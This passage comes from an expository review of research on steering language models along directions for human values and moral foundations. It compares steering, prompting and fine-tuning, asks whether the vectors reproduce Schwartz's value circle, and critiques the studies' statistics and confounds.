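To test steering outside questionnaires, Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write 3,000 dilemmas on 30 topics, such as food, money and faith, without naming the value at stake. They kept 2,973 after checking them by hand. GPT-4o-mini then compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and judged which expressed the target value more, with ties allowed. Both kinds of vector made the model express the target value more, and the prompted vectors did slightly better.

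To check whether the result depended on the judge, they repeated the comparison with three other models as judges. Agreement between judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.44 for the intrinsic vectors and 0.43 for the prompted ones. If wins, ties and losses were equally common, a kappa of 0.44 would mean that two judges agreed on about 63% of the dilemmas. The overall trends were similar with every judge, so the average result is more reliable than any single verdict.

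The order of the answers may also bias the comparison. The judge's prompt lists the unsteered answer first and the steered answer second, so a judge that tends to favour the second answer would favour the steered one. Showing each pair in both orders would remove this bias.

The prompt also tells the judge to consider only the target value. The dilemmas are supposed to force a choice between values, but an answer can win by saying more about security without changing its recommendation. In one example, Emily leads a software team and must decide whether to ask Jake, who has problems at home, to work extra hours. The unsteered model suggested a private conversation, flexible hours and a lighter workload. With the intrinsic benevolence vector, the model wrote that Emily should not ask Jake to work the extra hours and recommended similar support, along with counselling or time off.

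Han and colleagues use this example to show that an answer can already be so benevolent that it leaves little room for improvement. But the clearest difference between the two answers is that the steered one takes a side. If steering makes the model more decisive, its answers could win more often even if its priorities stay the same. Recording which option each answer recommends would measure what the model gives up for the value, which is closer to what Schwartz means by a value priority.

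### Real conversations and adventure games

Steering also raised scores on Value Portrait, a benchmark by some of the same researchers. Its 284 items are based on real user questions and model responses, and the model rates, on a six-point scale, how similar each response is to its own thoughts. These items resemble ordinary use more than the PVQ does, and the researchers didn't tune the vectors on them. But the model is still rating similarity to itself, so these scores could also rise if steering makes it more inclined to agree.

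The MACHIAVELLI benchmark avoids this problem. It consists of text adventure games in which the model chooses actions, and it measures how often those actions seek power or violate ethical norms. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with two of the ten values and report the changes relative to the unsteered model:

| Vector | Power-seeking | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic power | +6.6% | +9.0% |
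| Prompted power | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Intrinsic benevolence | −3.2% | −9.8% |
| Prompted benevolence | −3.1% | −7.5% |

This is the best evidence among the five tests that the vectors affect choices as well as words. The power and benevolence vectors have opposite effects, and a tendency to agree or general damage to the model would not easily produce that pattern. But the effects are modest, and without confidence intervals it is hard to say how reliable the smaller ones are.

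It is also unclear how specific the effects are to power. The power vector might make the model behave badly in general, or favour any action whose description mentions command or influence. Steering with the achievement and security vectors would help test this. If the power vector is specific, it should increase power-seeking more than the achievement vector does, even though power and achievement are neighbours on Schwartz's circle.

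### Directions for moral foundations

Moral foundations theory offers a second framework for the same kind of test. It divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each foundation from 14 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models form seven pairs, each with a base model and a version trained to follow instructions.

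They started with a set of short moral scenarios written by psychologists and used GPT-5-mini to expand it to about 200 scenarios per foundation, with human checks. They recorded the activation at the last token of each scenario, computed differences in means, and rescaled the resulting vectors to length 1.

They also included a control category, social norms, whose scenarios have the same format but show someone breaking a convention without doing anything immoral. In an invented example, a boy kicking a dog might be paired with a man wearing pyjamas to a meeting. Subtracting the social-norm scenarios from the immoral ones removes the format and the general idea of someone misbehaving, but not other differences between them, such as mentions of animals and injuries.

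Because the scenarios describe violations, the care direction comes mostly from texts about people being cruel. It is more likely to represent whether a text is about care than whether a person acts with care. Jin and colleagues compared characters who follow a value with characters who act against it, which should better isolate a character's attitude toward the value.

To test the directions on ordinary language, Yu and colleagues used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They scored each post by the dot product of its activation with the foundation's direction, then measured how far the labelled posts' scores were from those of the comparison posts. Their measure, the standardised Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, divided by the scores' standard deviation.

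In the seven base models, this distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, and all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed a significant difference. The directions therefore transfer from invented scenarios to real posts, and they exist before a model is trained to be helpful or harmless.

However, the separation is weak. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, a distance of 0.71 means a randomly chosen labelled post scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post 69% of the time. At 0.16, this falls to about 55%, and chance would give 50%. These distances also come from the best layer for each combination. Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable", which seems too strong for the Reddit results.

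In some layers, the direction pointed the wrong way, with the median labelled post scoring below the social-norms baseline. This happened in 33% of layers on average in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 4% in the instruction-tuned version. A direction from an arbitrary layer of the base model could therefore easily have the opposite meaning on natural text.

### Steering with a direction and with its parts

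Yu and colleagues then steered each model along its five directions and measured the effect with the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2). They expressed steering strength relative to the size of the activations, which makes models easier to compare. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose roughly linearly with positive steering and fell with negative steering.

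They chose the layer by how well the score responded to steering strength, so some of this regularity comes from the selection. The outcome was also measured with another questionnaire, so an agreement direction could produce the same straight lines by raising every score when added and lowering every score when subtracted. A better sign is that steering also shifted the answer to a question about political ideology as human data predict, with loyalty, authority and sanctity going together with conservatism.

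A sparse autoencoder can break a direction into smaller parts. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here dₖ is the direction of feature k, fₖ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant vector. Most fₖ are zero for any given activation. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues picked the ten features whose directions were most similar to the difference between that foundation and social norms.

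To find out what these features respond to, they ran the model on 50,000 web documents and had GPT-5.1 describe the passages that activated each feature most. In Llama-3.1-8B, some of the care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. This suggests that the model represents "care" as several related concepts, and that a single direction would be a kind of average of them.

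Steering with the sum of the ten feature directions had a larger effect than steering with the original direction in 17 of 20 cases. This would make sense if the original direction contains a lot that is irrelevant to the foundation, because choosing ten features discards most of it. But the researchers selected the features for their similarity to the original direction, so the features aren't independent evidence for it. In some cases the two methods also used different layers, each chosen to suit the method.

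How strongly a model responds to steering depends heavily on its training. For Mistral-7B, the average effect per unit of strength was 0.13 in the base model and 2.62 in the instruction-tuned one, a twentyfold difference. For the Qwen models, instruction tuning reduced the effect by a factor of two to four. Mistral's effect probably grew because the tuned model had learned to answer questions, so a change in its activations had more influence on the answer. Its representation of morality is unlikely to have become that much stronger.

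### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting a model to express a value is simpler than steering it with a vector. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, compared the two approaches on six open-weight models, with 1,282 Norwegian respondents as a reference. Their questionnaire has six items for each moral foundation, and each foundation's score ranges from 6 to 36.

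They first checked whether the models were really answering the questions. The questionnaire contains two control items with obvious answers, and 92.2% of the human respondents passed both under the researchers' rule. Only three of the six models did at least as well. Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse, giving answers around 5 to most items whatever their content, but its average scores still looked close to the human ones. Han and colleagues use the same model, so this is another reason to be careful with its PVQ scores.

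Another model, Qwen3-8B, passed the check with a probability of 99% when 1 was the lowest answer, but only 30% when the researchers reversed the scale. It seems to have chosen answers by the digit rather than by what the digit meant. Reversing the scale is a simple test that would also be useful for steering. A vector that represents security should still increase agreement with security items when the highest number means "Not like me at all".

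For prompting, Andersen and Dichas placed a short description of a person before the questions. One description emphasised care and fairness, and another loyalty, authority and tradition. They added up how much each description raised its own group of foundations relative to the other description. The total was between 20.0 and 32.6 points out of a possible 60 for the three models that passed the check. Because the descriptions practically name the foundations, the result mainly confirms that the models can follow the descriptions.

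Another description named no moral foundations. It presented the respondent as a fairly well-educated Norwegian adult in a welfare state, with moderate moral views typical of the population, who answers honestly and attentively. This brought all three models closer to the Norwegian average. The squared distance, which gives less weight to dimensions on which people vary a lot, fell by 44% to 77%. The word "moderate" may explain some of the drop, since Gemma 4's unprompted scores for care and fairness were near the top of the scale and the human averages were nearer the middle.

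The same description raised the probability that Qwen3-8B passed the check on the reversed scale from about 30% to 98%. The line about answering attentively may account for some of the increase, but a role-play prompt can evidently change whether a model engages with a questionnaire at all. Han and colleagues' prompted value vectors come partly from role-play prompts, so they may have a similar effect, although those prompts don't ask the model to be attentive. If so, this would help explain why the vectors' advantage is clearer on the questionnaire than in Qwen2.5-7B's free-form answers.

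For steering, Andersen and Dichas used activation addition with a single pair of sentences. These are the results for Gemma 4 with a vector that points from betrayal to loyalty:

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| α = +5 | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| α = −5 | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
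| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

Steering towards loyalty raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it raised authority and purity even more. Steering towards betrayal, which should have lowered loyalty, raised it slightly. In both directions, the main effect was to make the five scores more alike. The gap between the highest and lowest was 12.6 points without steering, 3.7 with α = +5 and 4.7 with α = −5.

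Steering towards betrayal also made the model's moral profile look more human. Its squared distance from the Norwegian average fell from 5.42 to 1.87, because the vector lowered the model's very high scores for care and fairness. Judged by this distance alone, the steering would look like an improvement.

Prompting clearly worked better than steering in this comparison, but the comparison was not a fair test of what steering can do. Andersen and Dichas acknowledge that they used one sentence pair per vector, tried only layer 15, and chose the strength on a model that had failed the attention check. Jin and colleagues used 100 matched pairs and an adaptive strength, and found that steering beat prompting by a wide margin on forced-choice questions. Han and colleagues don't report how much a value prompt alone raises the PVQ score, so their results don't show which method works better.

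### Steering compared with fine-tuning

People hold many values at once, and matching a whole profile is much harder than increasing one value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on this task. They gave the 57-item PVQ to 959 people in the United States and chose 152 of the resulting profiles to cover as wide a range as possible. Each profile contains scores for 19 values, relative to the person's own average.

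Their system first picks the values that matter for a question. A language model rates the relevance of each value v as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies this rating r by the person's score u:

s(v) = u(v) × r(v)

The system then uses the two values with the highest products. Suppose someone who has inherited £10,000 scores 0.8 on security, 0.6 on achievement, 0.3 on benevolence and −0.5 on stimulation. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, the products are 0.8, 0, 0.15 and −0.5. The system would therefore choose security and benevolence, even though this person generally cares more about achievement than about benevolence. It would also prompt the model to give stimulation less weight.

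Poole and Jahanbakhsh computed steering vectors from pairs of short answers, one that strongly expressed the value and one that did not. For fine-tuning, they expanded the same pairs into full answers and used LoRA-DPO (low-rank adaptation with direct preference optimisation) to train a small set of additional weights for each value, so that the model would prefer the answer expressing it. Because both methods start from the same pairs, differences between their results are less likely to come from the data.

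The tests used 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict, and measured how well the values expressed in each answer matched the person's profile. Prompting with the two selected values worked better than giving the model the whole profile or the person's demographic details. Adding steering to this prompt improved the match further, and adding fine-tuning instead improved it most.

Steering therefore seems to add something that a good prompt doesn't, though fine-tuning adds more. When the researchers steered with more than two value vectors at once, each one tended to have less effect and the answers were more likely to become incoherent. This is to be expected, because the vectors all share the same residual stream and the total change grows with each addition.

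The ranking could be different for other purposes. Steering needs no training beyond computing the averages, and a user can adjust its strength while the model is running. Fine-tuning is also less useful as evidence about a single direction, since it can change many parts of the computation. A better match to someone's profile shows that the method controls expression well, but many different internal mechanisms could produce that match.

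### Averages and individual inputs

Most of these results are averages over many questions, and an average can hide cases in which steering backfires. For instance, an average gain of 1.74 points could mean that scores rose by 1.74 on every question, or that they rose by 2.5 on 80% of questions and fell by 1.3 on the other 20% (0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.74).

Tan and colleagues found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that the effect of a steering vector varied widely between inputs, even within the dataset it was extracted from. On some inputs, steering had the opposite of the intended effect. They also found that biases unrelated to the behaviour, such as a preference for a particular answer option, could explain some of the variation.

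An average direction can easily be wrong for some of the examples that produced it. Suppose two matched pairs about household savings both have the activation difference (3, 0), and a third pair, about national security, has the difference (−1, 2). The average of the three is about (1.67, 0.67), and its dot product with the third difference is about −0.33. Steering along the average therefore moves the third example slightly away from its own positive version.

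*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* supports this explanation. It reports that steering is more reliable when the differences for individual pairs point in similar directions and when the positive and negative examples are well separated along the vector. The differences may be especially likely to vary in direction for a value such as universalism, which covers both tolerance and the protection of nature.

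Han and colleagues don't have matched pairs, but they could still test for this by splitting the 26,334 messages by topic, extracting a security vector from each part and comparing the directions. They could also report the share of PVQ items on which the score fell, as they report the shares of wins, ties and losses on the dilemmas. If the security vector worked for questions about savings and failed for questions about war, the average gain would mostly depend on how many questions of each kind the test contained.

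## Do the directions reproduce the structure of human values?

Steering tests mostly measure whether a vector raises the score for its own value, and many different vectors could do that. Schwartz's theory allows a stricter test because it also predicts how values relate to each other. If a security vector represents security, it should point in roughly the same direction as the vector for conformity, a neighbour on the value circle, and away from the vector for self-direction, on the opposite side. Steering towards security should then make the model express more conformity and less self-direction, whereas there is no obvious reason to expect either effect from a vector for a related topic such as savings accounts.

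Abootorabi and colleagues ran this test with 20 values, seven steering methods and seven families of open-weight models. They conclude that vectors reproduce the circle when they are computed from a model's activations, but not when they are optimised to change its output.

### Comparing 20 vectors with the circle

The 20 values are the 19 in the later version of Schwartz's theory plus "universalism: objectivity", the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view. The later version divides values more finely, for example by splitting security into personal and societal security.

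Each of the dataset's 26,428 examples contains a question, a value, an answer that supports the value and an answer meant to be neutral about it. All but 911 come from Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of 9,324 arguments from sources such as newspaper editorials and religious texts. Crowdworkers had labelled each argument with the values behind it. Abootorabi and colleagues turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its premise as the positive answer. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the neutral answers, using one of six strategies, such as pointing out practical difficulties or side effects. In a manual check of 100 generated answers, 89 were valid. Most of the others either still expressed the value or differed too little from the positive answer.

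The researchers used 200 examples per value, 180 to extract the vector and 20 to test it, and subtracted the average of all 20 value vectors from each one. The subtraction matters a lot because people wrote most of the positive answers and a language model wrote the negative ones, so every vector will contain some of the difference between human and machine writing. Suppose the vectors for security and self-direction are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98, and the average of all 20 is (10, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1.

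Centring also guarantees some negative cosines, because the centred vectors add up to zero. If they all have the same length, their average pairwise cosine is −1/19. A negative cosine therefore means that two vectors are less alike than usual, and steering towards one could still raise the other.

For the prediction, Abootorabi and colleagues place the values at equal intervals around the circle, 18° apart. Two values that are k steps apart have a predicted similarity of

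cos(18° × k)

This gives a predicted similarity of 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites, which are ten steps apart. The theory specifies the order of the values but not that they are equally spaced, so the main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the pairs are ranked. The correlation is 1 if the predicted and actual similarities put the 190 pairs of values in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

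Human answers follow the circle only loosely, so a perfect score would be surprising. It would be useful to know the same score for the correlations between human answers, since that is a more sensible target than 1.

### Vectors from activations and vectors from outputs

Four of the methods start from where the positive and negative answers lie in activation space:

- Contrastive activation addition uses the plain difference in means.
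- Sparse activation steering does the subtraction on the features of a sparse autoencoder. It drops rarely active features and those that both sets share, adds the remaining difference to the model's features, and converts the result back into an activation. It also adds back whatever part of the original activation the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.
- SphericalSteer rotates an activation towards the difference in means without changing its length.
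- ODESteer trains a non-linear classifier on the two sets and moves the activation in many small steps, each in the direction that the classifier currently favours.

The other three start from the model's output, and don't require the vector to resemble any difference between activations:

- OPT uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the positive answers more likely and the negative ones less likely.
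- BiPO trains a vector on preferences between answers and randomly flips its sign during training, so that adding it promotes one kind of answer and subtracting it promotes the other.
- COLD-Steer estimates how one small training step on the positive answers would shift the activations, then applies that shift without changing the model's parameters.

Two of these methods, SphericalSteer and ODESteer, have no fixed vector to compare, so Abootorabi and colleagues define every method's vector as the average change the method makes to the activations. As a baseline, they also average the unsteered activations at the last token of the positive answers, without subtracting anything for the negative ones.

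These are the rank correlations with the circle:

| Vectors | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
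| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The methods fall into two clear groups, though even the best results are far from a perfect circle. On the base Qwen model, the linear correlation for the sparse-autoencoder vectors is also 0.51, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variance in their similarities. The four activation-based results are not independent, since SphericalSteer rotates towards the difference in means and the sparse method is a filtered version of it. There is also little reason to prefer the sparse-autoencoder vectors to the plain difference in means, which scores higher on Llama.

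Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the output-based methods find shortcuts. These methods accept any direction that changes the answer, so the optimisation doesn't favour the one the model itself uses for the value. As evidence, they note that both kinds of method steer the target value about equally well. This is roughly true on the base Qwen model, where the output-based methods raised the rate of choosing the value-aligned answer by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points and the activation-based ones raised it by 9.4 to 11.7.

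This is not true on Llama, where the output-based methods gained 6.0 to 7.5 points, while the difference in means, SphericalSteer and the sparse method gained 17.6 to 19.9. Perhaps the optimisation worked badly there, and poor vectors have neither a strong effect nor a sensible geometry. ODESteer is some evidence against this, since it gained only 6.6 points on Llama but still had a correlation of 0.31. I would want to see output-based vectors that steer as well as the difference in means before concluding much from the absence of a circle among them.

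### Model size and instruction tuning

Within each model family, larger models reproduce the circle better. For the difference in means, the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grows from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 as Gemma 3 grows from 1 to 12 billion. SphericalSteer shows the same trend on Qwen3.5 and Qwen2.5, but the raw activations don't improve steadily with size.

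A model's family matters at least as much as its size. Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters scores 0.34, slightly more than Qwen2.5 with 32 billion (0.33). Gemma 4 with 31 billion scores 0.38, less than Qwen3.5 with 4 billion. This may reflect better training data in some families, as Abootorabi and colleagues suggest, but small differences between models are hard to trust. For the base Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in means has a correlation of 0.37 in their comparison of models but 0.50 in their comparison of methods. That gap is as large as the one between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5.

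By contrast, instruction tuning lowers the correlation on Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.46 to 0.24 for the difference in means, from 0.51 to 0.33 for the sparse-autoencoder vectors, and from 0.22 to 0.13 for the raw activations. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "value geometry drift" and think post-training may weaken the value structure that the model learned earlier.

They compared only one base model with its tuned version, so the drop may not be general. The drop also doesn't mean that value vectors work worse in tuned models, since the moral-foundation directions of Yu and colleagues pointed the wrong way in far fewer layers of the tuned Llama-3.1-8B than of the base version. Tuning could make each direction more reliable but their arrangement less like the theory.

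### The circle in other value vectors

Han and colleagues looked for Schwartz's circle in the shared axes of their intrinsic and prompted vectors, one axis for each of the ten basic values. On Qwen2.5-7B, the first two principal components, which are the directions along which the ten axes vary most, account for 72.5% of the variance between them. For ten random directions at right angles to each other, any two components would account for about 22%. When plotted on the first two components from Qwen2.5-7B, the values cluster roughly by Schwartz's four groups.

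That 72.5% could partly be an artefact, because singular value decomposition leaves the sign of an axis arbitrary. The shared axis for security, for example, could point towards security or away from it. In their method section, Han and colleagues fix the sign of the contrast axis but don't mention the sign of the shared one. If some shared axes were flipped, values with a lot in common would land at opposite ends of the plot, and that alone could make one component account for much of the variance.

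To measure the fit, Han and colleagues used Procrustes analysis, which rotates and rescales one set of points to match another as closely as possible. They report R², which is 1 for a perfect match, and compare it with the R² for random directions and for the real axes with shuffled names:

| Level | Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.556 |
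| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.464 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.472 |
| Ten values | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

The R² for the four groups is 0.6 to 0.7, but random directions already score 0.53 to 0.56 because a rotation can make almost any arrangement of four points fit fairly well. For the ten values, the shared axes score only slightly higher than random directions on two of the three models.

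Scores with the real value names do exceed those with shuffled names on all three models. Shuffling is the fairer comparison for the order of the values because it keeps the arrangement of the points and changes only which value each point stands for. However, the 95% intervals for the shuffled scores are so narrow (e.g. 0.154 to 0.177 for Llama) that they probably describe the average over many shuffles. A significance test needs the share of individual shuffles that score at least as high as the real names. Overall, these results are weak evidence for a circle on Qwen2.5-7B and weaker evidence on the other two.

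Jin and colleagues found a clear exception to the theory. Their ConVA vectors for security and self-direction point in similar directions, although these values are on opposite sides of the circle. One possible reason is that cosine similarity without centring includes everything the vectors have in common. Two vectors can be almost parallel before centring and opposite afterwards, like (10, 1) and (10, −1) in the earlier example. If that happened here, the two values may still be opposed relative to the others, but adding ConVA's security vector without centring it might also increase self-direction.

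### Two studies of moral foundations

Moral foundations theory groups its foundations into an "individualizing" family, which is about protecting individuals, and a "binding" family, which is about holding groups together. If the directions reproduce this structure, directions from the same family should be more alike than directions from different families.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested this on 1,200 examples made from Reddit posts, using a revised version of the theory with two individualizing foundations (care and equality) and four binding ones (proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). For the difference in means, the average cosine was about 0.10 higher within families than between them on both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The gap was less than 0.002 for the raw activations and between −0.03 and 0.03 for the output-based methods. The two kinds of method again gave different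 results, but six of the seven within-family pairs are binding, so the comparison mostly measures similarity among those four foundations.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found no such families among the directions for six moral foundations. He trained a probe for each foundation on three base models from Ai2's OLMo series, using 32 pairs of sentences per foundation. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. The directions for care and sanctity, which belong to different families, clustered together in 10 of the 16 layers of the 1-billion-parameter model. Directions computed from the difference in means didn't group into the two families either.

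Reblitz-Richardson checked the result with a permutation test. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so p would be 0.10 even if the theory's split fitted best. His p-values for the small model were between 0.40 and 0.80. The positive result from Abootorabi and colleagues is limited in the same way. Two foundations can be chosen from six in 15 ways, so the lowest p-value they could have got from one model is 1/15, or about 0.07. Six directions are too few to settle the question, and the two studies also used different foundations and different models.

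Reblitz-Richardson found that the angles between directions depend on the contrast set. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26. Six unrelated concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, averaged 0.013 when he gave each its own matched neutral sentences. When he instead compared non-moral texts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53. So the choice of neutral sentences alone can make unrelated concepts look more alike than the moral foundations do. He also acknowledges that the 0.26 might reflect emotional language in general.

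He then computed differences in means from a second set of texts, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, on the 7-billion-parameter model. Directions for the same foundation from the two datasets were less similar (cosines from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty) than directions for different foundations within his own dataset (average cosine 0.41). The second set had only five texts per foundation, so noise probably explains much of the gap, but it shows why a consistent arrangement within one dataset isn't enough to establish that the directions reproduce the structure of human values.

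### How strong is the evidence for a circle?

Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for their best correlation, using a standard test that treats the 190 pairs as independent observations. But the pairs come from only 20 vectors, and each vector appears in 19 pairs. If the security vector has a small error, for example, that error affects all 19 of its cosines.

The usual remedy is a permutation test, in which one shuffles the names of the 20 values, recomputes the correlation, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often a shuffled circle fits as well as the real one. The paper doesn't report one. If the 190 pairs were independent, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the dependence between pairs doubled that to 0.15, a correlation of 0.51 would still be about 3.5 standard deviations from zero, so it would very probably remain significant,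 though with a much larger p-value. The smaller correlations are less likely to remain significant. The raw activations' 0.22 would be only 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and the tuned model's 0.24 for the difference in means would be about 1.6.

So the vectors in the base models probably follow the circle to some degree, but it is much less clear that they do so because they represent values. Arguments about security and arguments about conformity both mention laws, rules and order, while those about hedonism and stimulation both mention travel and fun. Topics may therefore form a rough circle of their own. The neutral negatives make this explanation more likely, because they leave the topic in the vector.

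Abootorabi and colleagues don't report a text-embedding baseline, which would help here. An embedding model turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. One could compute differences in means from these vectors for the same 200 examples per value, centre them and compare them with the circle. If the correlation were also about 0.5, the circle would be a property of the texts, and we would learn little about how Qwen represents values from finding it there. If the correlation were about 0.2, Qwen would be adding to the structure already in the texts. The raw activations are a poor substitute for this baseline because they come from positive answers alone and lack the subtraction that seems to bring out the circle.

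The labels are another possible source. The 9,324 arguments became about 25,500 examples, so each argument appears under 2.7 values on average. Suppose that the directions a and b for two values are at right angles and equally long, and that a share q of the examples for each value also express the other. The two vectors are then

v₁ = a + qb and v₂ = b + qa

and their cosine is 2q/(1 + q²). If q is 0.3, the cosine is 0.55, even though the underlying directions have nothing in common. If crowdworkers tend to give neighbouring values to the same argument, which seems likely, the vectors will inherit a circle from the labels.

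Abootorabi and colleagues ran three checks on their data. The table gives the correlations on the base Qwen model:

| Data | Difference in means | Sparse autoencoder | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Fresh examples | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| More single-label examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The fresh examples show that the result doesn't depend on one lucky sample. Because every question and answer was also paraphrased, particular wordings are unlikely to explain it. But paraphrasing keeps the topic, so the circle could still reflect similarities between topics rather than between values.

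In the last check, the researchers preferred arguments with only one value label, but some values had too few, so only about half of the examples had a single label. The correlation for the difference in means fell by 0.14 on Qwen and by 0.07 on Llama. The researchers point out that the correlation for the raw activations fell too, and attribute the drop to the different mix of examples. But shared labels would also affect the raw activations, because those averages include arguments that express several values. If halving the overlap lowers the correlation by a third, removing all of it might lower it considerably more.

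The correlation is still 0.32 in the harder setting, well above the 0.01 to 0.07 of the output-based methods. I suspect a weaker circle would still appear with clean labels. A simple check would be to count how often each pair of values shares an argument, then test whether the circle still predicts the cosines after controlling for those counts.

### Steering one value and measuring the others

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested the second prediction, about behaviour. They steered the model towards each value in turn and measured how often it chose the answer aligned with each of the other 19. This gives a 20 by 20 table of changes in accuracy, with 380 entries off the diagonal.

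Some vectors raise almost every value, and some values are easy to raise with any vector. To remove both effects, the researchers subtract row and column averages. The usual correction also adds back the overall average, which would otherwise be subtracted twice. Suppose steering towards security raises the other values by 8 points on average, achievement rises by 6 points on average across all vectors, and the overall average is 4. We would expect security to raise achievement by 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 points. If it raises achievement by 7, the corrected entry is 7 − 10 = −3.

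Achievement went up even though its corrected entry is negative. Abootorabi and colleagues write that steering one value suppresses opposing values, but the corrected figures show only that opposing values rise less than expected. Only the uncorrected table can show whether a security vector makes a model less independent.

The researchers then averaged the corrected entries at each distance around the circle, from 1 step to 10, and measured how consistently the average fell with distance. A score of 1 means the average fell at every step. On Qwen, the activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the output-based ones 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, the activation-based methods scored 0.43 to 0.99 and the output-based ones scored below 0.

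These differences are fairly large, and averaging reduces the noise in individual entries. Each value has only 20 test questions, so changing one answer moves its accuracy by 5 points.

Abootorabi and colleagues present this as independent support for the geometry, since measuring the transfer doesn't involve cosines. But the two results are closely related. If steering along one value's vector changes the model's readout for another value in proportion to the overlap between the two values' vectors, vectors arranged in a circle will produce effects with the same arrangement. The test questions also come from the same labelled arguments. If many questions about conformity also express security, a security vector will do well on them for that reason alone.

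They also argue that a method's fit to the circle predicts its transfer better than its accuracy on the target value does. Across seven methods and two models, the rank correlation with one measure of transfer was 0.84 for fit and 0.78 for accuracy. With only 14 observations, a gap of 0.06 could easily be chance. The gap was 0.18 on a measure based on Schwartz's groups, which is more suggestive. Repeating the transfer test on questions from a different source, such as the dilemmas of Han and colleagues, would give better evidence than either gap.

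Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the relations between values in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* According to a summary by Abootorabi and colleagues, they gave models questionnaires under different roles, perturbed sparse-autoencoder features, and inferred a causal graph of which values influence which others. The models' graphs differed from the human one, but using them to choose interventions produced fewer side effects. A graph estimated from the model itself may therefore predict a vector's effects on other values better than the human circle does.

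### Knowing the circle and having priorities

Even if the directions reproduced Schwartz's circle perfectly, that would not show that the model holds any of the values. A psychology student who has read Schwartz can explain that people who value tradition tend to dislike novelty, whatever her own values are. A language model is likely to learn the same pattern because it helps predict text. If the first half of a speech praises obedience, for example, the second half is more likely to praise order than adventure.

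Schwartz's circle also describes differences between people. Researchers find it by correlating answers across many respondents. One respondent's answers give only an order of priorities. Someone who values security most and someone who values adventure most both fit the circle. Similarly, two models could have the same angles between their 20 vectors and give opposite advice on how to spend an inheritance, because the angles don't show which value takes priority.

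The results on training fit this reading. The circle is clearest in base models, which have learned to continue text by all kinds of people, and fainter in the one tuned model that Abootorabi and colleagues tested, which is supposed to respond as a single consistent assistant. If the circle reflected the model's own priorities, one might expect tuning to sharpen it. Reblitz-Richardson found that the average cosine between moral-foundation directions rose from 0.06 to 0.34 in the first 5,000 steps of training, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, so the relations between the foundations began to form long before anyone trained the model to behave in a particular way.

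Testing whether a model's own values have this structure would require comparing versions of the model with different priorities, much as surveys compare people with different priorities. One could train many copies of a model, each to favour a different value in its choices, and then measure how often each copy favours all the other values without steering or value prompts. If the copies trained to favour security also chose conformity more often and self-direction less often, their dispositions would follow the circle, regardless of the angles between the value vectors.

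## When a value direction counts as a causal mechanism

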